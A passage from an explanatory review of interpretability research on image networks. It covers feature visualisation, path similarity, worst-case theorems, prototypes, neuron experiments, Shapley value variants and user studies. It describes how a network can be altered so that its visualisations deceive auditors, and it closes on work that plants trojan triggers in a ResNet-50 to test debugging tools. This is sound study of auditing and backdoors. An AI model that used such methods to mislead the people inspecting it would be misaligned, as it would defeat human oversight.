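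Testing the altered networks on unfamiliar photographs would reveal very little. On NINCO, which contains none of ImageNet's classes, the network with the detector gave the same answer as the original 98.6% of the time, and the network with the extra units always did.

Visualisations alone could therefore badly mislead an auditor who didn't train the model. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a known trick is easy to test for, though a developer could then change the trick. Real exemplars aren't a safe substitute, since Nanfack and colleagues showed that retraining can also change which photographs activate a unit most.

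Most developers don't want to sabotage their own models, but the experiment still matters for ordinary networks because it proves that a unit's response to photographs doesn't determine what a search will find. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a mismatch.

### Path similarity

If a synthesised cat shows what a network looks for in real cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, in the middle of the network as well as at the end. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with a measure called path similarity:

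1. Run two images through the network and record the activations in one layer.
2. Rank that layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.
3. Average the correlation over many pairs of photographs from the same class, over pairs from different classes, and over pairs that combine a visualisation with a photograph of its class.
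4. Put the result for visualisations on a common scale:

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis, r_same and r_diff are the three averages. A result of 1 means a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A result of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an unaltered Inception-V1, using Olah and colleagues' method to synthesise ten pictures for each of ten classes. The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, which means that the activations there for a synthesised cat were no closer to those for a real cat than the activations for a pizza would be. It rose in the last third, but this is weak evidence of a shared path, because the pictures were made to activate a unit in the last layer.

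Visualisations look so unlike photographs that unfamiliarity alone might explain the result. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs from NINCO, whose classes weren't in the network's training data. Except in the last few layers, activations for NINCO photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than activations for visualisations were to those for ImageNet photographs of the same class. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore can't explain the gap, but visualisations may be much further from the training data than NINCO photographs are.

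Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This is a very broad conclusion to draw from one recipe, one network and ten classes. A picture that fails their test is a poor guide to how the model treats photographs, but it may still show something else that the model responds to. In the toy model with the score max(x1, 2·x2), the optimised input correctly shows that x2 can produce a yes, even though real inputs get a yes through x1.

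Even a synthesised image that passes the test can mislead people about what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and every cow in the training data stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass because it would activate the same units as the photographs, although the cow has nothing to do with the unit's response. Priors that import features from natural images can easily produce such a picture. Real exemplars pass automatically, because they are photographs, and can mislead people in the same way.

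### What a maximum leaves open

Better pictures might pass the path test, but the theorems apply to any method that only searches for extreme activations. They assume a perfect search, which finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and the values of those activations. They concern how well someone could then predict the activation for a new input.

Take two units with a single input x between 0 and 1. Both have an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and both rise all the way:

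- Unit A rises slowly to 0.1 at x = 0.5, then steeply to 1.
- Unit B rises steeply to 0.9 at x = 0.5, then slowly to 1.

The two units have identical visualisations, so the visualisations can't be used to tell them apart. At x = 0.5, the safest guess for the activation is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for either unit. The units' activations differ by more than 0.4 over half of the interval, so the problem isn't limited to that point.

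Sharper bends would push the unavoidable error towards 0.5, which is half the range of activations. The error never has to be larger than that, because the midpoint is always within half the range of the true value. The main theorem shows that, for many kinds of function, nobody can guarantee a better prediction. Take any rule for turning visualisations into predictions, and any function f of the given kind. There is always a function f′ of the same kind that has the same visualisation as f, and for which the rule is wrong on some input by at least

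(f_max − f_min) / 2

where f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest activations. A second theorem covers the easier task of telling whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. The table shows the results for different kinds of function.

| What the user knows about the function | Error that no rule can rule out | Can the user reliably tell high from low? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the range | No |
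| It is a neural network, even one trained to fit data as well as possible | Half the range | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | Half the range | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | Half the range | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | A quarter of the range | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Half the range, unless the limit is tight | Only if the limit is tight |
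| It is linear in two or more inputs | Half the range in some cases, none in others | Not in general |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | None | Yes |

A synthesised example can be ambiguous even for a linear unit. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9·x1 + 0.1·(1 − x2) and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·(1 − x2) both have their maximum at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1). At (1, 1), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. A visualisation of the maximising input shows a high x1 and a low x2 for both functions, but not which input matters more.

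If the inputs could take any value, a penalty on their length would resolve this, because a linear model's exemplar would then be proportional to its weights. Up to a scaling factor, it would be (0.9, −0.1) for one function and (0.1, −0.9) for the other. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such penalties can help with linear functions.

The theorems extend to real exemplars. Two functions can have the same five highest-scoring photographs and still behave very differently on photographs close to those five. Real exemplars show how the model treats those particular inputs, but they reveal no more about how it treats other inputs than a synthesised picture does.

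These are worst-case results, like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on attributions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the functions in their proofs are simple enough for ordinary training to find, but do not establish how often it does. Some evidence suggests that trained units are easier to predict than the worst case. In experiments, people who saw visualisations of a unit could tell better than chance which of two photographs activated it more, although the photographs had extremely high and extremely low activations. The theorems are consistent with these successes, but they imply that success on some units does not guarantee success on others.

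The theory suggests that units should be easier to interpret when their activation changes in a simpler way. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using earlier data on how well people could interpret each one. They started searches from photographs that already activated a unit strongly, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units with straighter searches were somewhat easier to interpret (a correlation of magnitude 0.36), but only when the measurement covered the first few steps. The distance of the search from a straight line showed no relation to interpretability. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

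### The reply from Prototype Generation

Prototype Generation is an attempt to make pictures that pass the path test. Tagade and Rumbelow define a prototype as an input that maximises the score for a class while keeping the network's activations close to those for natural inputs. Their method has four parts:

1. Start with random pixel values, then adjust the pixels until the network considers every class about equally likely. The starting image therefore favours no class.
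2. Change the pixels to raise the score for the chosen class, with a smoothness penalty. The quantity to minimise is −S(x) + H(x), where S is the class score and H is the penalty.
3. Apply random transformations throughout the search. They rescale the image to between 70% and 130% of its size, rotate it by up to 180 degrees and shift it by up to half its width and height.
4. Stop after 512 steps.

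The search changes pixels directly because Tagade and Rumbelow found that the Fourier method, which changes the coefficients of waves instead, made pictures less representative of the class.

The method was tested on 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and two networks, ResNet-18 and Inception-V1. For each class, the test compared the activations of the prototype and of individual photographs with the average activations of 100 photographs. The table shows the Spearman correlation, averaged over all layers.

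| Compared with the average for the class | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On Geirhos and colleagues' scale, these averages are about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for Inception-V1. Prototypes therefore matched the class average better than real photographs did.

The result was less uniform when Tagade and Rumbelow examined each layer. Prototypes had a higher rank correlation than photographs in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of Inception-V1. Prototypes also did better on a measure based on the size of the differences between activations, in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1.

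Tagade and Rumbelow also give examples from a public implementation of Olah and colleagues' recipe. For a mosquito net, an Alaskan malamute and a flute, its pictures had average correlations between 0.22 and 0.33 in ResNet-18, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for the prototypes. The older pictures are further from their classes than photographs of other classes usually are. This supports what Geirhos and colleagues found about the older recipe, but is also good evidence that optimised images don't have to fail the path test.

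A prototype's lead over real photographs is harder to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues compared individual images with each other, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with an average. Every photograph has peculiarities that the average lacks, so a picture containing only what the class shares can match the average better than any real photograph. The prototype is therefore typical in one sense, but not more natural than a photograph. The raw correlations for prototypes, same-class photographs and other photographs are also similar through most of the network and differ clearly only near the end.

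The choice of settings is another reason for caution. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting on one class, goldfish, in ResNet-18, and kept the combination whose prototype had the highest path similarity to 100 natural goldfish photographs. A method tuned to score well on a test will tend to do so. However, goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, the same approach worked on a second network, and the best five combinations scored almost the same, between 0.560 and 0.564. The method still needed natural images to choose its settings, so even its search isn't fully data-independent.

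High path similarity also does not solve the problem of the cow on grass. A more direct test is to use a prototype to predict how the network will treat new photographs, as Tagade and Rumbelow did with prototypes of an academic gown and a mortarboard.

They acknowledge that they don't address deliberate manipulation. Their search also starts from noise, so a saboteur could probably train a detector to recognise the images the search produces.

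They respond to the theorems by arguing that ordinary test sets have the same weakness, since two models can agree on every test example and differ on some future input. This is true, but the comparison slightly overstates the case for visualisations. If the test examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will meet, its error rate on them is a good estimate of its error rate in use. An input found by maximisation isn't a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate that rate. Tagade and Rumbelow avoid this problem by recommending prototypes as a complement to test sets. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend visualisations for exploring a model but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

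### Tests on living neurons

Neuroscientists have used synthesised images to study brain cells, whose responses they can measure but whose workings they can't read off as a formula. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, worked with the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see:

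1. They showed about 5,000 natural images to each of five mice and recorded the responses of more than 2,000 neurons per mouse.
2. They trained a network to predict each neuron's response to an image.
3. For 150 neurons in each mouse, they used activation maximisation to find the image with the highest predicted response.
4. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same neurons.

The network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the neurons' actual responses to the synthesised images. In one mouse, the researchers also cropped 5,000 new natural images to the size and position of each neuron's synthesised image, matched the contrast, and searched them for the neuron's best match. The synthesised image produced a stronger response in 114 of 150 neurons, and the difference was statistically significant for 52 of them. Another 11 neurons responded significantly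 more to the natural image.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, synthesised images using the responses of real neurons instead of a model. They showed monkeys sets of 40 images from a generator network and measured how strongly a neuron, or a small group of neurons, fired for each. They kept the ten best images and made 30 new ones by recombining and mutating the codes of successful images, repeating this for up to 250 generations. In 25 of 46 experiments, the strongest responses to synthesised and natural images differed significantly, and the synthesised image produced the stronger response in all but one of these.

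In a related experiment, Bashivan and colleagues (*Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, 2019) used synthesised images to control whole groups of neurons in V4, a later visual area than the primary visual cortex. They achieved a good deal of independent control over neurons that respond to overlapping parts of the image, though they describe the method as "not yet perfect".

These experiments show that a search can find inputs that strongly affect a real system, in some cases more strongly than thousands of natural images do. Walker and colleagues needed to test their images on mice because a network trained on natural images may predict responses to unnatural ones badly. For an AI model, the equivalent test is trivial because the search already uses the model itself, and running the finished image through it confirms the score. The experiments therefore don't address the objection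 of Geirhos and colleagues, who accept that visualisations get high activations but doubt that they explain the response to ordinary images.

Some neuroscience results bear on that objection. Walker and colleagues found that the best natural patches strikingly resembled the synthesised images, so the features in those images do occur in nature. Ponce and colleagues report that a natural image's similarity to the evolved images predicted how strongly a neuron would respond to it, which is much closer to what a reader wants from an exemplar.

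However, the image that excites a neuron most can be a worse guide to its other responses than a simple linear model. Walker and colleagues also fitted a linear model to each neuron, which gives a template showing how each part of the image affects the response. They used the synthesised image as a template in the same way. The linear template predicted the neurons' responses better, even though it usually excited them less when shown as an image. On average, only 1.6% of the natural images had a predicted response more than half as strong as the response to the synthesised image.

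A single best image can also fail to show the variety of images a neuron responds to. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a follow-up that used Walker and colleagues' procedure to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response unchanged.

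### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who use attributions have a similar dispute over unnatural inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in the features whose values aren't yet fixed:

- The interventional version fills them in without regard to the fixed features. It corresponds to the independence assumption in much of the commonly used software.
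- The observational version uses values that tend to occur together with the fixed ones, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition.

The boat example from the discussion of priors shows the difference. The score was x1 (the boat), which had a correlation of 0.8 with x2 (the water). An image might have x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.

In the interventional version, fixing x2 never changes the average score, so the boat gets an attribution of 1 and the water gets 0. In the observational version, fixing x2 at 1 before fixing x1 raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8, because images with that much water usually contain something like a boat. Fixing x2 after x1 changes nothing. The water's attribution is therefore (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the boat gets the remaining 0.6.

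Some critics object that the observational version gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and others that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of values that may be impossible. Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. They describe the interventional version as true to the model and the observational version as true to the data.

They illustrate the first case with loans. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and set up to ten features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear on the scale they measured. In a linear model with weights β and feature averages μ, the interventional attribution of feature i is

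φi = βi · (xi − μi)

The output also falls by exactly this amount when the feature is set to its average. The experiment is still a fair illustration of why an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs the interventional version.

In the second case, from cancer research, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model using Lasso, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the others. The observational version found more of the 40 genes than the interventional version because it also credited genes that the model had ignored. A biologist looking for genes to test cares about the disease, not about which of several similar genes one model happened to use.

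Changing the model worked about as well as changing the explanation. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated features, the interventional version found more of the true genes. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the observational version took six hours. Changing the model seems better when the aim is to learn about the data, because the attributions then describe both the data and what the model uses.

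The observational version can also help detect indirect bias. When applied to a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths among 25,535 people, it gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't receive. It could similarly show that a model's outputs depend on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary check for correlations could also reveal this.

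*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial and reports results for both. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes an alternative that depends on why the features are correlated. In the boat example, the water would get 0, as in the interventional version, if a common cause produced the correlation, and 0.4 if changing the amount of water itself changed x1.

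The same choice arises with synthesised exemplars. The boat without water, from the uncorrelated prior, is true to the model, while the boat with plenty of water also reflects the data. Neither quite shows how the model treats real inputs, because that question is about the model's behaviour on only some of its possible inputs. Real images can help to answer it if the correlation is imperfect, since comparing images with the same x1 but different amounts of water would show that the water has no effect.

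If x1 and x2 were always equal in real images, no such comparison would be possible. A model that scores x1 would give the same output as a model that scores x2 on every real image, and the observational version would give each feature half the credit in both models. The interventional version would distinguish the models, but only by running them on images where x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the data.

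## What do people learn from each kind of explanation?

People may learn nothing from an explanation even if it describes a model correctly, so researchers also test explanations on people. They usually use a prediction test, in which people see an explanation and then predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In a forward test, people predict the output for an input. In a counterfactual test, they see an input with its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

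### Real and synthesised references

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a forward test to compare real exemplars with synthesised ones. They studied units of Inception-V1 and synthesised the images with Olah and colleagues' method. Each trial concerned one unit:

1. The participant saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The references were all photographs or all synthesised. In a control condition there were none.
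2. Two new photographs appeared in the middle of the screen, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation.
3. The participant chose the photograph that seemed likely to activate the unit more, and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 3.
4. The screen then showed the correct answer.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with image networks, and covered 45 units. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with real references, 82% with synthesised ones, and close to the 50% expected from guessing without references. When they were correct, they were very confident more often with real references than with synthesised ones, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

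The second experiment had 23 participants, of whom ten were experts and 13 were lay people. It covered 80 other units and varied the number of references. Real references did better in all four layouts, including the smallest and the largest:

| References shown | Real | Synthesised |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 65% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

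Experts did no better than lay people, and both groups did better with photographs. Units that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant. The samples were small, but photographs had the advantage in both experiments. The size of that advantage is less certain, since the same layout gave a gap of 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second.

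Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthesised images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

### Do extreme photographs favour real references?

Borowski and colleagues anticipate the objection that real reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are also real. They reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. They add that people defend synthesised images because they capture a unit's feature more precisely, and greater precision should help with photographs too.

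This is a good reason to test on photographs, but a weaker reason to test on extreme ones. In the trials with nine references, the strongly activating references and the correct answer all came from the 110 of 50,000 photographs that activated the unit most. Photographs from such a small group often look alike, so a participant could match them without knowing which feature the unit responds to.

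If the top photographs for a grass unit all show cows in fields, someone who wrongly concludes that the unit detects cows will still correctly choose another cow in a field over a city street. The test would reveal the mistake only if it separated cows from grass, for example by pairing a cow on a beach with an empty lawn. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to photographs that produce less extreme activations.

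### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test in which overall likeness doesn't help participants. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Because both copies came from the same photograph, participants needed some idea of which part of the picture mattered.

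The project involved 323 crowd workers. The main results come from 50 workers in each of five conditions, plus two of the researchers, who took every version of the test.

| References shown | Correct answers from crowd workers |
|---|---|
| Nine synthesised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthesised images, or nine photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% to 67% |
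| None | 60% |

All the references helped a little, and none helped significantly more than another. If people know the answer on some trials and guess between two options on the rest, 60% correct means knowing it on 20% of trials, and 67% means knowing it on 34%. By the same calculation, the 92% in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment would mean knowing it on 84%.

Even the gain from 60% to 67% may overstate how much people learned from the references. Without seeing any references, a person could score 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was least covered, or by always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied area. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

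Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier test with crowd workers and again found that photographs helped more. The change of task therefore probably explains why the advantage disappeared. This supports the suspicion that part of the 92% came from matching similar pictures. But the result on the new task counts equally against synthesised images, whose main claimed advantage is that they separate causes from correlates. If they did so in a way that people could use, they should have helped more than photographs on that task.

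The patches limit what the test can show. They all had the same size and shape, so a patch over a dog's eye would also hide some of its fur. Participants did better when the unit's activation differed more between the two copies, which suggests that some trials were hard because the patches made little difference to the unit.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with the same task as Zimmermann and colleagues but, unlike them, found no significant benefit from Olah and colleagues' method. They showed four pictures at a time instead of nine and used different networks, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Neither their study nor the user studies of VITAL compared synthesised images with real photographs, so these studies don't show whether newer synthesised images would work better than photographs.

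### Larger models and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the original test, with two different photographs, to nine image networks that differed in size, design and training data. They tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

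People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the references were photographs. They were right less often with synthesised references, again for every network, but these references helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations than for an ordinary network of the same design. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder.

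The researchers then made the test photographs less extreme for two of the networks, taking them from the 99th percentile of activation but keeping the same references. Accuracy dropped sharply with real references and fell almost to chance with synthesised ones. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, the researchers tested only real references, and accuracy fell further. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions.

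This result answers part of the fairness objection. If real references had been more useful only because the test photographs were extreme, their advantage should have disappeared with milder photographs. Instead, synthesised references lost nearly all their value before real ones did. The result also fits the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues, which imply that the extremes of a function need not reveal how it behaves in between. People who see only the images that activate a unit most strongly, real or synthesised, learn little about its ordinary behaviour.

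Zimmermann and colleagues consider whether the harder test was unfair, because a unit might respond most strongly to one thing and moderately to another. They argue against this because the units' activations have a single smooth peak rather than separate clusters. That is fairly weak evidence, since an activation is only one number. A unit could respond very strongly to cats and somewhat less to cars, and the two ranges could still blend into one smooth curve. References showing only cats would then not help with cars.

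Testing people is also expensive. The researchers estimate that covering all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic measures. One option is to have a language model make the predictions using the explanations, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. If a language model can guess the output from the input alone, a high score is weak evidence of what a person would learn.

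### Explanations of single cases

The tests on image units compare real with synthesised material, but all their explanations are generic. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran prediction tests mostly on explanations of single outputs. They used two classifiers. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five methods:

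- LIME and anchors.
- A "decision boundary" method, which lists the changes that lead from the input to a counterfactual.
- A prototype method, which shows the stored example most similar to the input and the features that make them similar.
- A composite of all four.

In their forward test, Hase and Bansal explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They did this because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, so people who see one for a test input can read off the model's answer, which was a flaw in earlier studies. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then predicted again. Only the explanations had changed, so they were the most likely cause of any improvement. The model got half of the test inputs wrong, so people couldn't do well by always giving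 the true label.

The study collected 2,166 responses from 32 students, some of whom took a second test. Before seeing explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for income. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

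| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's on income and the prototypes' in counterfactual tests. Even these may be due to chance, because with 20 comparisons at the 5% level, we would expect one significant result on average if no explanation had any effect. The margins of error were also wide, at 8 to 13 points either way, so the other methods may have had benefits that the study was too small to detect.

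One of the failures shows why an explanation of one case may not help with the next. The model rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and there were two other changes. Participants had to say whether the output would change, but the anchor no longer applied, so it gave them no information about the new output. Across all the methods, seven of 13 answers were right.

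The prototype result is this study's closest test of generic explanations, but it mixes generic and instance-specific explanation. A prototype represents part of a class, but the choice of prototype and the list of shared features depend on the input. The prototypes were also part of a separate network, not the classifier that the other methods explained. The gain appeared only when people saw the prototype next to the case they were judging. In the forward test, where they had to remember what they had learned, accuracy fell slightly.

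### Feeling that one understands

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. They found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. The composite method was among the best rated, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this gap between how well people feel they understand and how well they perform. Psychologists call it the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand a device such as a crossbow, but they rate their understanding lower after having to explain how it works.

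Participants played private lenders who received a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven features of each loan request. A table showed 16 requests at a time, with every feature shaded red or blue according to its Shapley value. Participants could sort the table, draw new requests and try out invented ones. At several stages, they rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that they understood the relative importance of the features.

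| Stage | 40 people with a moderator | 107 people online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not tested | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. People had learned something, but much less than they thought. Most online participants realized this only when they saw their results, while many moderated participants became less sure as soon as they had to write an explanation.

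Six participants thought aloud as they worked. Their comments suggest that they understood the individual explanations but made mistakes because they struggled to judge how typical each one was. Some concluded from a few striking cases that, for example, self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. A Shapley value doesn't show this kind of interaction, because it reduces a feature's effect in one case to a single number.

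The Shapley values do not explain the whole illusion, however. The online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any, and they raised the average by only 0.42. The study shows that people overestimate what they learn from single cases. It does not show whether they would overestimate less with an explanation of the whole model, because no group took the prediction test with a generic explanation or without any explanation.

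### Summaries of an agent's strategy

An agent that acts over time raises the same problem, because a heat map for one move doesn't show how the agent acts in other situations. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined heat maps with strategy summaries, which are short videos of selected moments from an agent's play. They trained one Pacman agent with the normal rewards, one with rewards only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts.

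The agents' networks estimate the future reward Q(s, a) of taking each action a in a state s. The summary method, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, measures the importance of a state as

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

If the two best actions are worth 10 and 9.8, the choice hardly matters and the importance is 0.2. If they are worth 10 and 2, the importance is 8. The method takes the most important states first and skips any that look too similar to those already chosen. Each video showed five states with the ten steps before and after each one.

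The 133 participants saw either these summaries or videos of states drawn at random from the agent's play, and saw them either with or without heat maps. They then did two tasks:

- They named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. Without heat maps, people who had seen the important states scored 2.5 for naming objects, compared with 1.5 for those who had seen random states. With heat maps, the scores were 2.55 and 0.73.
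- They chose the better player from each pair of agents. Without heat maps, they were right 70% of the time with important states and 54% with random ones. With heat maps, the figures were 71% and 65%, and this difference wasn't significant.

Heat maps made no significant difference in either task. Among people who saw important states, those with heat maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies, mainly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pacman. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.088).

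The choice of states therefore mattered more than the heat maps. This doesn't show that generic explanations beat instance-specific ones, because all participants saw videos of the agent's general behaviour, and both tasks were about that behaviour rather than explaining a particular move. Huber and colleagues had no condition with heat maps alone, because a heat map needs a state, and choosing which states to show is already a decision about how to present the whole strategy.

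The result is more relevant to choosing real exemplars. People learned more from unusual states in which the choice of action had large consequences than from random states, which are more typical of an agent's play.

Heat maps may also be a poor kind of instance-specific explanation for this purpose. Huber and colleagues mention earlier studies in which heat maps helped people predict an image classifier's output, but only to about 60% accuracy. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the heat maps with a breakdown of the expected reward by source, which had improved people's understanding in an earlier study.

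### Where the results conflict

Studies disagree about whether people who already have explanations of single cases also benefit from a generic one. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), generic explanations improved understanding in some studies and in one case kept people from trusting the model too much. In other studies, they only added to the workload. The survey attributes the difference to the task: generic explanations helped with tables of data, as in predicting whether someone will reoffend, where the link between the data and the prediction is hard to see, but not with text, where people could check a prediction by reading.

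This is plausible, but the survey cites only two studies on each side. Hase and Bansal's results partly fit, since LIME helped people predict the model for income records but not the one for reviews. People started out worse at predicting the review model, so the reason can't be that they already knew the answers. Reading a review helps someone judge whether the model is right, but doesn't help them foresee when it will be wrong.

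How useful an explanation is also depends on what people want to know. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts judged explanations of an automated decision. Some found a generic summary of Shapley values completely unhelpful for understanding the decision, while most found the Shapley values for that case at least somewhat helpful. These results are opinions, not test scores, and the experts were asked about one decision, which a generic summary doesn't address.

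*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether a counterfactual teaches more when it covers a range of cases. An ordinary counterfactual might be that a house would pass a certain price if it had 95 square metres of floor space. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 90 to 110. The 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model, and saw ordinary counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation.

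When participants could see the model's prediction, only the interval group estimated the true prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The interval group also chose to rely on the model more often, except when some facts about the house were hidden. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so they go too far in calling intervals clearly superior. When participants later had to predict the model's output for new houses, no group did better than the one without explanations.

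None of these experiments varies an explanation's scope and its material separately, so they can't show which matters more. They also test people on different inputs, and the choice of inputs alone can determine which explanation leads to better predictions. In the toy model with the score max(x1, 2·x2), someone who has seen heat maps for real samples will expect a yes when x1 is high, while someone who has seen only the optimised input will expect a yes when x2 is high. On inputs from the data, where x2 never exceeds 0.3, the first person can predict every yes and the second will miss them all. On the input (0.2, 0.5), the first person will wrongly predict a no, and the second has a good chance of being right.

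## Which kind of explanation reveals faults that the available data miss?

Explanations built only from existing samples would not warn the toy model's developers about inputs such as (0.2, 0.5), but the search for a synthesised exemplar can go beyond the data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* and test it by planting faults in a network and checking which tools help people find them.

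They add that a user who already has the right data may do just as well by looking at the model's answers directly. The horse classifier is a counterexample, because researchers noticed the source tags only by using heat maps.

### Twelve planted faults

A trojan is a planted fault that makes a network respond to a particular trigger with a particular wrong class. Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that recognised the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To plant them, they trained the network further on data in which a few images had both a trigger and the corresponding wrong label.

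| Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked | Faults that people found with some tool by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted onto the photograph | A smiley emoji turns any photograph into a bullfrog | 92% to 98% | All four |
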